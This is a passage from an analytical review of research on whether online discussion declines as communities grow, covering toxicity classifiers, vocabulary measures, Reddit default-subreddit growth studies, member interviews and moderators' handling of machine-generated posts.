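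Avalle and colleagues interpret a score of 0.6 as meaning that 6 out of 10 readers would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this reading. Google's developers set the scale on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, far more than in any real forum, and the score does not correspond to the share of readers who would agree. Researchers can still use a threshold to rank one dataset above another, but "8 per cent toxic" is not the share of comments a typical reader would object to.

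Google also retrained the classifier without announcing every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored about 99,000 text fragments in February 2023 that other researchers had scored by 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. If a researcher had scored each year's comments as they appeared, such a change would have looked like a sudden drop in toxicity. Scoring all the comments at once avoids this problem, but toxic shares from studies done in different years still cannot be compared.

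Perspective learned mainly from recent comments, so it may also miss insults that were common in the 1990s. To test the effect of such misses, Avalle and colleagues relabelled as toxic a random share of the Usenet comments it had rated clean. Their result about thread length held up except in the "talk" dataset, where it failed even at small error rates. The test did not cover the overall level of toxicity. If 3 per cent of the comments Perspective rated clean were toxic, Usenet's toxic share would rise from about 7 to about 10 per cent.

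According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text. The Usenet replies that Jones and colleagues measured averaged more than 100 words, or roughly 600 characters, so this cutoff could exclude an insult at the end of a typical reply but not one in a tweet. Both errors would make Usenet look more polite than it was, which weakens the case that toxicity has stayed the same but makes it even harder to argue that it rose.

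Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 existing datasets, so that researchers can compare new classifiers with Perspective after it closes.

### Shorter comments

In the second study, *Patterns of linguistic simplification on social media platforms over time* (2024), Di Marco, Loru and colleagues used the English comments in the same collection, about 300 million from 50 million users. They removed punctuation, links, numbers and very common words, and reduced the remaining words to their stems, so "bus" and "buses" counted as one word.

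Only nine datasets from five platforms covered enough years to show a trend, and none came from Reddit. The average number of different words fell on Usenet, Facebook and Voat, among both occasional and heavy users, but not on Twitter or YouTube. The ratio of different words to all words barely changed on any platform, so where people used fewer different words, it was mainly because they wrote fewer words overall.

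To separate vocabulary from length, the researchers used Yule's K, a measure that depends little on how long a text is:

K = 10,000 × [Σ V(i) × (i/N)² − 1/N],

where N is the number of words and V(i) is the number of different words that occur exactly i times. For a long text, K is about 10,000 times the probability that two words picked at random are the same word, so a higher K means a poorer vocabulary. "Free buses now please" has a K of 0, while "free buses free buses" has a K of 2,500. Short comments make K jumpy, since one repeated word raises it to 200 in a ten-word comment but only to 8 in a fifty-word one.

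Their other measure uses gzip, a common compression program that saves space by storing repeated passages once:

g = (original size − compressed size) / original size.

If someone pastes the same line a hundred times and the text compresses from 3,000 bytes to 90, g is 0.97. A comment with no repetition hardly compresses, so its g is near zero.

Di Marco and colleagues then took 6,000 comments a year from each dataset, 516,000 in all, and used a statistical model to estimate the year of each comment from its platform and these three measures. The table converts their results into days, showing how much later or earlier the model dates a comment when one measure is a standard deviation higher and the others stay the same.

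| Platform | More different words | Higher K (poorer vocabulary) | Higher g (more repetition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 134 days earlier | 29 days later | 83 days earlier |
| Usenet | 20 days earlier | 4 days later | 281 days earlier |
| Voat | 4 days earlier | 4 days later | 66 days earlier |
| YouTube | 242 days later | 3 days later | 22 days earlier |
| Twitter | 1,526 days later | 3 days later | 119 days earlier |

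The paper reports that recent comments have a poorer vocabulary on all five platforms, but outside Facebook the effect amounts to three or four days, in data that span six years or more. The model explains about 87 per cent of the variation in dates, partly because it is given each comment's platform, which already narrows the possible dates. For example, no Usenet comment in this collection is later than 2005. The largest effect in the table is an increase in the number of different words in Twitter comments. A likely reason is that Twitter doubled its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017. *Spatio-Temporal Variation of Conversational Utterances on Twitter*, which used data from when the limit was 140 characters, had found that messages were getting shorter.

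Di Marco, Loru and colleagues (2024) posted the preprint, *The Evolution of Language in Social Media Comments*, six months earlier. It has the same table of results and also includes a separate check for each platform. In that check, K was significantly higher in later comments on Facebook and Usenet, but not on YouTube or Voat, and it was very slightly lower on Twitter. "Poorer vocabulary" therefore fairly describes two of the five platforms.

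The drop in repetition may be a side effect of length. Gzip finds fewer repeats in short texts and can even make a very short comment bigger, so shorter comments get a lower g even if people write just as repetitively as before. The model controls for the number of different words, but only linearly, which may not be enough. In the preprint's separate checks, repetition fell clearly on Usenet, Facebook and Voat, only slightly on YouTube, and not at all on Twitter. YouTube and Twitter are also the two platforms where comments did not lose words, as one would expect if length were the cause.

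The two versions differ mostly in their explanations. The preprint attributes the trends to universal human behaviour. The published paper adds a theory from linguistics that languages become simpler when many adults with different habits have to understand each other. This would link simpler language to bigger and more mixed communities, but the researchers did not compare large communities with small ones, so the theory remains a suggestion. The published conclusion also says that algorithms favour simple, emotional language and that this could narrow the range of ideas people share, but the study measured neither effect.

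### Evidence that language did not get worse

*The Digital Flynn Effect* (Smirnov, 2017) reached the opposite conclusion about VK, a Russian site similar to Facebook. It analysed 1.3 billion words from the public posts of 942,336 users in Saint Petersburg and found that the average word got longer between 2008 and 2016. The title refers to the long rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century. Word length is a crude measure, but it tracked school performance, with graduates of the city's best-performing schools using longer words than graduates of its worst.

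Among users aged 15 to 23, the average word got 0.05 letters longer with each calendar year, or about 8 per cent over the whole period. Growing up explains only part of this, since 15-year-olds in 2016 used longer words than users of any age had in 2008. The year people joined made no difference, so the increase did not come from a change in who signed up. This is useful for studying the effects of growth, because comparisons of whole platforms usually cannot rule out such a change.

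The largest jump came between October and November 2010, just after VK merged its news feed with users' personal pages. Perhaps people wrote differently once they knew their posts would appear in their friends' feeds. The redesign seems to have shifted the measure more in one month than ordinary change did in any other. A researcher who didn't know about it might have attributed the jump to a change in the users themselves.

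The VK and Rome results are compatible. Smirnov measured the length of words in posts on people's own pages, while Di Marco and colleagues measured the number and variety of words in comments, mostly under other people's posts. A person can use fewer words and still choose longer ones.

The Rome study does not give a trend for Reddit. A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Language (D)evolution in the Digital Age* (Vickery, 2026), partly fills this gap by applying six measures of vocabulary to ten years of comments from r/teenagers, r/college, r/parenting and r/retirement. Vickery found little evidence of a trend in either direction. The most consistent change was a modest rise in the use of sophisticated words in r/teenagers and r/college. Differences between communities and between users were clearer than differences between years.

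Some of the shortening may be unrelated to online discussion. *Variation of sentence length across time and genre* (2025) found that English sentences have become shorter in every genre it examined. Shorter text is also not necessarily emptier. *The rising entropy of English in the attention economy* measured word entropy, which is high when a text uses a wide variety of words and the next word is hard to guess. Entropy rose in American English over the twentieth century and was highest in the shortest kinds of media.

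*Involvement drives complexity of language in online debates* (Amadori, Cirulli and colleagues, 2025) applied K, gzip and a readability formula to about 3,000 influential Twitter accounts that posted about COVID-19, the war in Ukraine or the 2021 climate summit. Accounts with more negative and offensive tweets tended to use more complex language. Ranking these accounts by complexity would therefore tend to place the less civil ones higher, so neither complexity nor civility can stand for quality in general.

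### What is missing from the archives

All of these measures reveal little about low-value comments. The reply "This." has a toxicity near zero and a K of 0, the same K as a comment in which every word is different. Di Marco and colleagues would have excluded it, because they removed common words such as "this" and then dropped comments with no words left. If replies that only express agreement had risen from a tenth of all comments to a third, neither of the Rome studies would have shown this as a decline.

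The range of topics is also narrow. The Rome group collected some general conversation, but mostly discussions about subjects that strangers have long argued over: news, politics, conspiracies, vaccines, climate and science. The collection contains almost none of the discussion people have in mind when they say that a forum about bicycles or programming used to be better.

Devices changed at the same time as the platforms. Usenet's users typed on keyboards, while many Facebook users between 2009 and 2016 were moving to phones, where a long reply takes more effort. The archives do not record which device people used. A shorter comment could therefore result from information overload, a smaller keyboard or a new custom, and researchers cannot tell which from the text alone.

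The most serious gap is in the evidence about growth. The collection's Usenet data ends in 2005, its Facebook data begins in 2009, and its Reddit data begins in 2018, thirteen years after Reddit started. The r/news dataset covers a single year. Comparing Usenet in 1995 with Reddit in 2020 therefore can't separate the effects of growth from those of the other changes that came with it. Some of the longer series, such as Voat's, begin when the platform was new, but the researchers did not relate the changes in them to the number of members. Testing whether growth harms discussion requires records of the same community before and after it grew, such as a subreddit that suddenly gained many new members.

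## Natural experiments with sudden growth

Whatever makes a forum grow may also change its discussion. If a cycling forum starts covering electric bikes, it may gain thousands of members and a different kind of comment, and researchers can't tell from its archive whether the new members or the new topic changed the comments. Reddit's list of default subreddits largely avoids this problem, because company staff decided which subreddits to add. A subreddit that joined the list kept its subject and voting system while its audience multiplied.

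Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017), in *Better When It Was Smaller?*, treated these additions to the default list as natural experiments, comparing subreddits before and after a change imposed from outside. They collected 45.7 million comments from ten popular subreddits that became defaults in July 2013 or May 2014, including r/books, r/EarthPorn (landscape photographs) and r/NotTheOnion (true news stories that sound like satire). r/NotTheOnion had 239,805 subscribers just before it joined the list and over 3 million a year later. Across the ten subreddits, comment scores dipped and then recovered, complaints did not increase, and the subreddits kept their subjects. With growth, however, people concentrated their comments on a smaller share of the posts.

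### Scores, complaints and subjects

Lin and colleagues compared each subreddit in the 12 months before the change, the six months during it and the 12 months after. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to account for lasting differences between the subreddits and for heavy moderation. A month counted as heavily moderated if more than about 10.4 per cent of comments were deleted. The table shows the difference from the first 12 months, and its last column shows the difference that heavy moderation made.

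| Monthly measure | During the change | Year after | Heavy moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average comment score | −0.35 | +0.30 | +0.61 |
| Comments with a complaint (percentage points) | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.04 (may be chance) |
| Topic distinctiveness (0 to 1) | −0.003 (may be chance) | +0.005 (may be chance) | +0.008 (may be chance) |

In the regression, the score started at 4.88, complaints at 1.21 per cent of comments and distinctiveness at 0.26. The score therefore fell by about 7 per cent before ending about 6 per cent above its starting level.

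To count complaints, the researchers had software expand two seed phrases about reposts and bad posts into a longer list, which included "troll post" and "downvoted". A comment counted as a complaint if it contained any phrase on the list. This method would miss a comment that said the subreddit had gone downhill, and it would count a joke about being downvoted.

They measured topic distinctiveness with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Each month they compared the mix of topics in 1,000 random comments from a subreddit with the mix in 1,000 comments from all over Reddit. A distance of 0 means the same mix, and 1 means no topics in common. Taken at face value, the margin of error rules out a fall in this distance of more than about 0.017 in the year after the change, or 6 per cent of the starting level. The true margin is probably wider, because successive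 months in one subreddit resemble each other and the regression treats them as independent. The measure also covers only what people discuss, so it could miss r/books filling up with comments like "I loved this one", which are still about books.

Heavy moderation had a larger effect on scores than joining the list did. But moderators choose when to delete more, and deleting unpopular comments can raise the average score even if nobody writes better ones. According to the paper's abstract, strong moderation also kept complaints low, but the regression does not support this.

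### Attention gathers on fewer posts

Lin and colleagues also drew a network of the commenters in each subreddit every month. They linked two people if both had commented on at least two of the same posts. If people spread out over many posts, most of them have few links, and if they crowd under the same popular posts, many people have a lot of links. The share of people with d links was roughly proportional to

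d^−α,

which is called a power law. The smaller the exponent α, the more people have very large numbers of links.

The exponent fell as the subreddits grew, following

α = a × MAU^−c,

where MAU is the number of monthly active users, the people who commented at least once that month, and a and c are constants. For the ten subreddits together, c was about 0.156. Tenfold growth multiplies α by 10^−0.156, or 0.70, so the exponent falls by 30 per cent. Doubling the number of active users lowers it by 10 per cent. When the researchers fitted each subreddit separately, c ranged from 0.077 to 0.280, which means that tenfold growth lowers α by anything from 16 to 48 per cent.

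The constants from the joint regression give an α of 2.26 for a subreddit with 1,000 active users and 1.58 for one with 10,000. If the power law held exactly, the share of people with at least ten times the minimum number of links would be 10^−(α−1), or 5.5 per cent in the smaller subreddit and 26 per cent in the larger one.

This fits the theory of information overload, in which readers rely more on votes as the number of posts grows. But the exponent is an indirect measure, and the share of comments on the busiest 1 per cent of posts would be easier to interpret.

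The relationship does not seem to depend on sudden growth, since Lin and colleagues also found it in r/facepalm, which never became a default subreddit. But the number of active users also tended to increase over the years, so if a change to Reddit's software had pushed people towards the most popular posts across the site, the result would look like an effect of community size.

### Why a dip might be temporary

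The ten subreddits grew in two ways. In seven of them, the number of active users kept growing over the next year, by between 42 and 203 per cent. In r/EarthPorn, r/books and r/nosleep, a subreddit for horror stories, it jumped and then stayed about level. To explain the difference, Lin and colleagues proposed a simple model of turnover:

MAU(t+1) = (1 − p) × MAU(t) + c,

where p is the share of active users who leave each month and c is now the number of newcomers. The community stops growing when departures equal arrivals, at c/p active users.

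The same model can illustrate why scores might dip and recover, although Lin and colleagues did not use it for this. In an invented example, a quarter of a community's active users leave each month (p = 0.25) and 5,000 newcomers arrive, so the community is stable at 20,000 active users. It then becomes a default subreddit, and 50,000 newcomers arrive each month.

| Months after the change | Active users | Newcomers' share |
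|---|---|---|
| Before | 20,000 | 25% |
| 1 | 65,000 | 77% |
| 2 | 98,750 | 51% |
| 3 | 124,063 | 40% |
| 6 | 167,964 | 30% |
| 12 | 194,298 | 26% |

The community ends up ten times as large, but the newcomers' share returns to its original level because it always equals p at equilibrium. If newcomers write worse comments until they learn the customs, the average comment gets worse for a few months and then recovers.

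Over the first six months, newcomers make up 44 per cent of active users on average, 19 percentage points more than before. If newcomers and others write equally often, newcomers' comments would have to score about 1.8 points lower than everyone else's to lower the average score by 0.35. That gap is large relative to an average of 4.88, though not implausible. The researchers did not separate newcomers from old members, so nobody knows whether it existed.

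The theory that newcomers arrive faster than regulars can teach them fits a dip followed by a recovery better than the theories about overload and votes for quick jokes do. But the recovery doesn't prove that anyone taught the newcomers, because in the model it would also happen if every newcomer who wrote badly left after a month.

### What the average score can hide

There is good reason to doubt that the higher scores in the year after the change reflect better comments. Scores also rose steadily in r/facepalm, which never became a default, and Lin and colleagues report similar patterns in other non-default subreddits. Their regression does not control for such a trend. The middle of the last period comes 18 months after the middle of the first, so a trend of only 0.017 points a month would produce the entire rise of 0.30. With that trend, scores in the middle period would have been about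 0.15 above the baseline if the change had not happened, which would make the dip 0.50 rather than 0.35. r/facepalm had no major dip, so joining the default list probably did cause the dip in the other subreddits, but their later rise may have happened anyway.

A larger audience can also raise average scores without any change in what people write. Suppose a subreddit gets 20,000 comments a month, and together they receive 100,000 more upvotes than downvotes, for an average score of 5. If growth brings ten times as many comments but eleven times as many net upvotes, the average rises to 5.5. Votes are quite likely to grow faster than comments in a default subreddit, where many new subscribers read and vote but never comment. Lin and colleagues' hypothesis was about the percentage of upvotes, which depends less on audience size, but they tested it with scores.

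They acknowledge that newcomers may also simply outvote the old members. Newcomers can likewise hide a rise in complaints among old members. Suppose old members write 2,000 comments a month, of which 1.2 per cent are complaints. After the influx, their annoyance doubles that share to 2.4 per cent, but newcomers write another 18,000 comments, of which 1 per cent are complaints. The overall share falls to 1.14 per cent. A study could detect the old members' annoyance by following them separately.

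Reddit's staff picked communities that they thought would suit everybody, and the researchers then picked ten popular ones, so a small forum for a specialised hobby might react differently. Kiene and colleagues had concluded from interviews at r/nosleep that moderators and voting had protected the community. In the Community Data Science Collective's *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2017), they welcomed the new study's results as a quantitative test of their own findings. The test is only partly independent, because r/nosleep is one of the ten subreddits. After the initial jump, r/nosleep also had a much easier time than r/NotTheOnion, since its active users increased by only 8 per cent in the year after it joined the list, compared with 125 per cent.

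### A day on the front page

Far more subreddits experience a short burst of attention than ever became defaults. *Understanding Community Resilience* (Chan, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,306 posts from 1,320 subreddits that reached r/popular, a feed that millions of Reddit users browse daily. On average, these posts had 45 times as many comments, 70 times as many newcomers and 42 times as many removed comments as other posts from the same subreddit. Removals grew roughly in line with comments, which suggests that the visitors did not break the rules much more often than regulars, unless the moderators fell behind.

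The subreddit's overall rate of commenting rose by a median of 85 per cent at its peak, and the effects lasted about 12 hours. The effects were shorter and weaker in subreddits with stricter moderation and in those that had reached r/popular before, perhaps because their moderators had learned from experience. These results cover many more communities than the ten in Lin and colleagues' study, but a crowd that leaves the same day puts much less strain on a community's customs than newcomers who keep arriving every month.

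One case suggests that regulars can become politer when more people are watching. After the financier Jeffrey Epstein died on 10 August 2019, r/conspiracy reached Reddit's homepage. *Effects of Mainstream Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (Attanasio, Corso and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.3 million posts and comments from that year and found that the toxicity of established members' posts dropped by 1.14 standard deviations of its daily level when he died, and had not rebounded by the end of the year. The larger audience is only one possible explanation, because the subject of the discussion changed on the same day and moderators may have become stricter.

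Attanasio and colleagues also found that people who first posted in the month after Epstein's death left sooner than those who first posted between his arrest on 6 July and his death. Their language also remained less like the regulars' than the language of people who had joined after the arrest to discuss Epstein, though the differences were small. The researchers conclude that sudden visibility attracts a large crowd that does not stay long.

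Their figures don't fit this conclusion very well. By their count, 135,641 people first posted in the five weeks between the arrest and the death, and only 97,275 in the month after it. Their data also begin in January 2019, so a regular from 2018 who took a break until July would count as a newcomer. The earlier group probably contains more of these returning regulars, who would stay longer and sound more like the community. Checking a longer archive could show how much of the difference this explains.

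### r/antiwork and r/WallStreetBets

Communities also grow because of news coverage, but that growth is not independent of their discussions. r/antiwork, a subreddit about worker exploitation and life without jobs, had 80,000 subscribers at the start of 2020. In October 2021, journalists began to write about its members' stories of quitting, and it gained over 330,000 subscribers in two weeks, an increase of 57 per cent. *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (Medlar, Liu and Głowacka, 2022) analyses 12 million comments on about 300,000 posts from January 2019 to July 2022. The number of posts had begun to grow exponentially on 9 October, six days before the first of those articles, so the press accelerated the growth but did not start it.

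Long-standing members complained that the subreddit used to discuss how society could function without unnecessary labour and now consisted of real and fake text messages to bosses. Medlar and colleagues tested this with a topic model for each of three periods: before the press coverage, from then until January 2022, and the following six months. "Quitting", "Reddit" and "mental health" were the three largest topics in every period. Seventeen topics appeared in all three periods and made up 61 to 74 per cent of the discussion. The researchers concluded that there had been no major shift, and they found no evidence of declining quality.

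The detailed results support the old members more than this suggests. The table shows some of the topics as shares of the discussion. A dash means the model found no such topic.

| Topic | Before coverage | October 2021 to January 2022 | January to July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting | 10.2% | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| Leisure | 8.1% | – | – |
| Economics (capitalism, basic income, socialism) | 6.9% | 6.8% | 3.6% |
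| Labour rights | 3.1% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| Improved wages | – | – | 5.8% |

Talk of quitting did not increase, so the members were wrong about that. But leisure disappeared as a separate topic, economics shrank by almost half, and conditions at work took up more of the discussion. This looks like a move from criticising work to improving it, a division Reddit users had noticed between the radical moderators and the newer members. The model divided the first period into 25 topics and the last into 40, which makes the average topic smaller. This accounts for some of the change, but it can't explain why the labour rights topic grew.

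The method was also poorly suited to testing the complaint about text-message screenshots. Because many posts on r/antiwork were images, the researchers analyzed only the comments, not the posts. They also excluded posts with fewer than 50 comments, about a third of the total. Many near-identical screenshots could therefore annoy regulars without much changing the topics found in the comments.

The number of comments per post on r/antiwork stayed about the same throughout, but the people who wrote the posts changed. Until October 2021, people who posted only once wrote about as many posts as the most active 1 per cent of posters. By July 2022, one-time posters wrote almost half of all posts. Much of the forum had become a place where people told one story each and a more stable group commented on the stories.

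Participation in r/antiwork collapsed because of an interview that a moderator gave to Fox News on 25 January 2022, which members widely criticised. The number of comments peaked over the next three days and then fell by 46 per cent on 29 January. Between 26 and 28 January, 4.4 per cent of the heaviest commenters wrote their last comment. Subscriptions nevertheless continued to rise for months, so anyone who judged the community by its subscriber count would have missed the collapse.

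r/WallStreetBets, where people discuss risky investments, grew even faster. It went from 1.7 million subscribers to about 8.5 million in January 2021, according to *Democratization of Retail Trading* (2023), when its members drove up the price of shares in GameStop, a chain of video game shops. Ul Haq, Braud and colleagues (2022), in *Short, Colorful, and Irreverent!*, compared the newcomers with long-term users. The newcomers wrote shorter comments with more emojis, and their activity closely followed the share prices.

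The newcomers were also less likely than regulars to choose their next topic based on how the community had received their earlier ones. If votes are one way a community teaches its customs, these newcomers learned them slowly. Many had presumably come for the money and did not care much what the regulars thought.

*From Reddit to Wall Street* (2021) found that members' sense of shared identity grew as the scheme succeeded, despite the constant arrival of new users. Shared success may strengthen any group's identity, so it is hard to predict from this case what would happen to a forum that grew fivefold without such a success.

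### Who stays and who does the talking

*The Effects of Group Size and Time* (Panek, Hollenbach and colleagues, 2018) examined member turnover and the distribution of comments among members. It used six years of data from 30 popular subreddits, according to the University of Alabama's *Reddit Study Shows How Growth, Aging Affect Online Communities*. As the subreddits grew and aged, a smaller group of contributors wrote more of the discussion, and new contributors became harder to keep. Lin and colleagues' study concerned concentration among posts rather than contributors. A growing subreddit may have both, with a few people writing much of what appears under a few posts.

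Online communities usually age as they grow, but some of the subreddits in the University of Alabama's *How growth & time affect online communities* help separate the two effects. Panek's team measured monthly churn, the share of one month's commenters who do not comment in the next. r/food lost a little more than half of its commenters each month at the start, and its churn rose steadily over the years, but no faster when the subreddit grew sharply in 2014. In r/IAmA, where users interview people, churn rose even while the subreddit shrank. r/funny was far larger than r/food, yet its churn stayed low and stable as it grew. Age therefore seems to explain rising churn better than size does, and subreddits on general subjects seem less affected than those for particular hobbies.

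These figures also cast doubt on Lin and colleagues' suggestion that some subreddits kept growing because too few people were leaving to balance the arrivals. In their model, a subreddit that is only halfway to its new size after a year loses 6 per cent of its active users a month, whereas r/food lost more than half. The churn figure is too high for the model because it includes people who skip a month, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. It seems more likely that the subreddits kept growing because the number of newcomers kept rising.

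A constant supply of newcomers can also lower an average while every existing member improves. Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues found this in 1.17 billion Reddit comments from 2007 to 2014 (*Averaging Gone Wrong*, 2016). The average comment got shorter, but when they grouped users by the year they joined, comments in every group got longer after an abrupt initial drop.

Suppose veterans write 1,000 comments averaging 40 words. A year later they write 1,000 comments averaging 42 words, and newcomers add 2,000 averaging 25 words. The overall average falls from 40 words to about 31 even though nobody's comments have become shorter, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

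Departures don't explain why comments got longer within each group. People who left early tended to write longer comments than those who stayed, so their leaving should have shortened the average. The increase within groups weakens the case for information overload on Reddit, since overloaded members should write shorter replies as the site grows. It also means that a veteran and a researcher could honestly disagree about whether Reddit users were making less effort, because the veteran is thinking of familiar people while the researcher is averaging over everyone.

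Studies of language give mixed evidence on how much newcomers change a community. *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (2021) compared subreddits of different sizes and found that larger ones had less distinctive vocabulary. Growth may not be the cause, because subreddits about specialised subjects tend to be small and full of jargon. Atcheson, Koshy and Karahalios (2024) followed communities over time and found that their language became less distinctive as they grew, but the association was small, and neither newcomers nor existing members consistently drove it.

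In *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure influence in both directions. For 112 growing subreddits started in 2018, they modelled each person's words as a mixture of the subreddit's own vocabulary and the vocabularies of other subreddits where that person had recently commented. They then tested how well the model predicted the words of people who were not in its training data.

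A model in which everyone fully adopts the local language did slightly worse, and one in which people simply keep their old language did much worse. Communities therefore influence newcomers more than the reverse, though newcomers also have some influence. In nine subreddits examined more closely, long-time users conformed more than newcomers, and conformity was higher where the subject was narrow and the rules were strict.

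If newcomers conform this much, a huge influx may barely change a community's language. Suppose newcomers take 20 per cent of their words from elsewhere and old members take 10 per cent. When newcomers make up a quarter of the community, as in the turnover example, 12.5 per cent of all words come from outside. If their share jumps to 77 per cent, that figure rises only to 17.7 per cent. It falls again as the newcomers' share shrinks.

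## What members and moderators report

r/nosleep, one of the ten default subreddits that Lin and colleagues studied, has an unusual rule: readers must treat every horror story as true. Even complimenting the author on a "nice story" breaks it. Newcomers who did not know this could have spoiled the forum with polite comments about the story, and neither a toxicity classifier nor a topic model would have detected the damage. The people who were there could describe it.

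### Two million subscribers at r/nosleep

*Surviving an "Eternal September"* is a study of a subreddit that took four years to reach about 240,000 subscribers. Reddit put the subreddit on its default list in May 2014, and within a year it had over 2 million, according to a summary of the study on the research group's blog. The researchers interviewed 12 people, who largely agreed that the forum had come through the growth well. One said it had got bigger "but not necessarily worse".

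The interviewees gave much of the credit to the moderators. A dozen were in place when the influx began, and they recruited more. They agreed on decisions in a private subreddit so that they enforced the rules consistently. Ordinary members helped by reporting comments that broke the rules and downvoting them until Reddit's software hid them. The software also caught obvious violations through AutoModerator, displayed a reminder of the rules in the comment box, and limited writers to one story every 24 hours.

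These tools spared the regulars from correcting each newcomer personally. A reminder in the comment box takes none of their time, however many people read it, and a downvote takes a second.

Some members disliked the strict rules. After the influx, the moderators barred supernatural stories, such as those about demons or vampires, to push newcomers towards believable ones. This annoyed experienced writers who thought they could make a demon believable. One writer said he now contributed less often, and another member said the comments were not "very organic" because the rules kept people from chatting about their own experiences.

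Only one of the 12 interviewees described himself as a former member, and the researchers warn of "survivor bias" because the people most bothered by the growth may have left before the interviews. All 12 had joined by 2013, so none of them arrived during the influx. Four were moderators, who were partly assessing their own work. The interviewees did not recall any large exodus of writers or moderators, which is somewhat reassuring, but they would have been less likely to notice readers leaving.

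### Why some people prefer small communities

Hwang and Foote (2021) interviewed 20 people for *Why Do People Participate in Small Online Communities?*, finding them through subreddits that had stayed small for years, typically with 5 to 100 contributors a month. The subreddits' topics included a discontinued manga, a breakfast food and a fibre art technique.

Many of these people valued expertise. A member of a subreddit about data archiving said he could ask a technical question there directly, but in the larger parent community he would have to explain what he was doing and why. The narrow subject keeps away most people who would need that explanation.

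Interviewees also thought that few people posted in small subreddits just to collect karma, the points Reddit users earn for popular contributions, because a small audience gives few points. They generally expected fewer bots there too, but spam bots overran a small subreddit that one interviewee had founded. He purged the posts, and almost nobody posted there again. He told the researchers this by February 2021, well before ChatGPT existed, so spammers did not need modern language models to reach small forums.

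Hwang and Foote had expected to hear about friendships but found very few. Most interviewees paid no attention to usernames, even in tiny subreddits. They felt they belonged to a group of like-minded people, but they were interested in the posts, not in who wrote them. Most would not mind growth if the community kept its character, and some wanted more to read. One hoped new members would come in a "trickle".

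Most of these reports came from current members describing communities they had chosen, and some of their praise was hard to disprove. When someone tried to scam a subreddit about a defunct band, one member concluded that the scammer could not be a "real" member. Anyone who reasons this way will think well of the community whatever happens in it. Agreement among members is also an unreliable sign of quality, since a subreddit devoted to mocking a disabled influencer had little internal conflict too.

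### What members want and which rules leaders write

In a University of Washington dissertation, *Improving Online Community Governance at Web Scale*, Weld (2025) collected Reddit users' own descriptions of what they valued in a community, then surveyed members of many subreddits about those values. Members most often put quality of content first and generally put size and democracy last, so few seem to want growth for its own sake.

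The desire for more safety was more than twice as strong among members of the largest communities as among members of the smallest. People in smaller communities also spoke more favourably of their moderators. Both findings are consistent with size causing problems, but they compare different communities. News and meme subreddits, whose members are the most critical of their moderators, are also more common among large subreddits. Moderators considered democracy less important than other members did and wanted less of it, so judgments about whether a change improves a community depend partly on who is asked.

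Community leaders can at least say when growth forced them to act. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (Kiene, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 40 leaders of subreddits, fan-run wikis and servers in the Fediverse, a network of independently run sites, many of them similar to Twitter. A wiki documenting fashions and trends attracted people who wrote articles about their own style, so its leaders banned such articles. A server for a city's musicians restricted self-promotion because advertisements were crowding out conversation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one subreddit at times received a new post every 15 or 20 seconds, so its moderators made a rule that moved everything about the pandemic into a single thread.

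In the musicians' case, members acting in good faith caused the trouble. One concert notice is useful to other musicians, but a hundred crowd out other posts. A forum can therefore get worse as it grows, even if the average newcomer posts the same things as the average regular.

The number of rules is still a poor measure of decline. Several Fediverse leaders had copied the rules of the network's best-known server, partly to convince the people running other servers that their own was responsibly run and should not be blocked. A new server may therefore have a rule against spam before it has received any. Leaders also changed rules when activity fell, and one wiki relaxed its requirements after members complained of feeling suffocated.

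### How moderators look for machine-generated text

Those interviews took place in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and rules about AI soon followed. *AI Rules?* (2024) compared two crawls of the same set of subreddits and found that the number with a rule about AI had risen from 1,348 to 2,808. That was only 1.2 per cent of the set, but among the largest subreddits the share rose from 8.4 to 17.1 per cent. Leaders copy rules and write them as a precaution, so these figures show growing concern but not necessarily more machine-generated text.

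Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023, all from communities that restricted AI content. Nine complained that AI content was of poor quality. Ten objected that it defeated the purpose of their community, which was for people to share what they had made themselves. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where users ask for simple explanations, said this applied even to accurate AI answers, because readers could already get accurate answers from Google or Wikipedia. By this standard, the quality of a comment depends partly on whether a person wrote it.

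Some moderators accepted limited use of AI. One from r/AskHistorians, where experts answer questions about history, would have allowed a specialist on Germany to write an answer in German and have ChatGPT translate it.

To find machine-generated text, 12 of the 15 moderators looked for typical phrases or structures. Six also checked the account, for instance to see whether a polished post read quite differently from the user's other comments. Some looked for false statements about subjects they knew, or for a tone that was wrong for the subreddit. Six pasted suspicious posts into text detectors, but few trusted the results. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit for short fiction, said that one detector had flagged every poem.

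A user can paste in a long answer within seconds, but a moderator has to read all of it, perhaps check its facts, and then look through the user's history. One moderator described watching an account for a while before acting, for fear of banning an innocent person. Another recalled that the moderators of r/AskHistorians needed help from Reddit's staff to stop an attack by bots using ChatGPT.

Seven of the moderators said machine-generated text had become less common after they made rules against it. People may instead have become better at hiding it. Moderators rarely learn about their mistakes. Nobody tells them when they approve a machine-generated comment, and they hear about a wrongly removed human comment only if its author appeals. Lloyd and colleagues found it worrying that most of the moderators were confident in their methods and unaware that those methods might be biased.

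Some Stack Exchange sites banned AI answers and others did not, which allows a partial check on what moderators report. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) compared the two groups using a text detector. After the bans, the sites with a ban had a significantly lower share of answers that the detector rated as more than 90 per cent likely to be machine-generated, but such answers did not disappear. This supports the moderators who thought rules helped, although users who edited their answers to sound more human would also have lowered the share. Lloyd and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such bans also reduced the number and quality of questions and answers.

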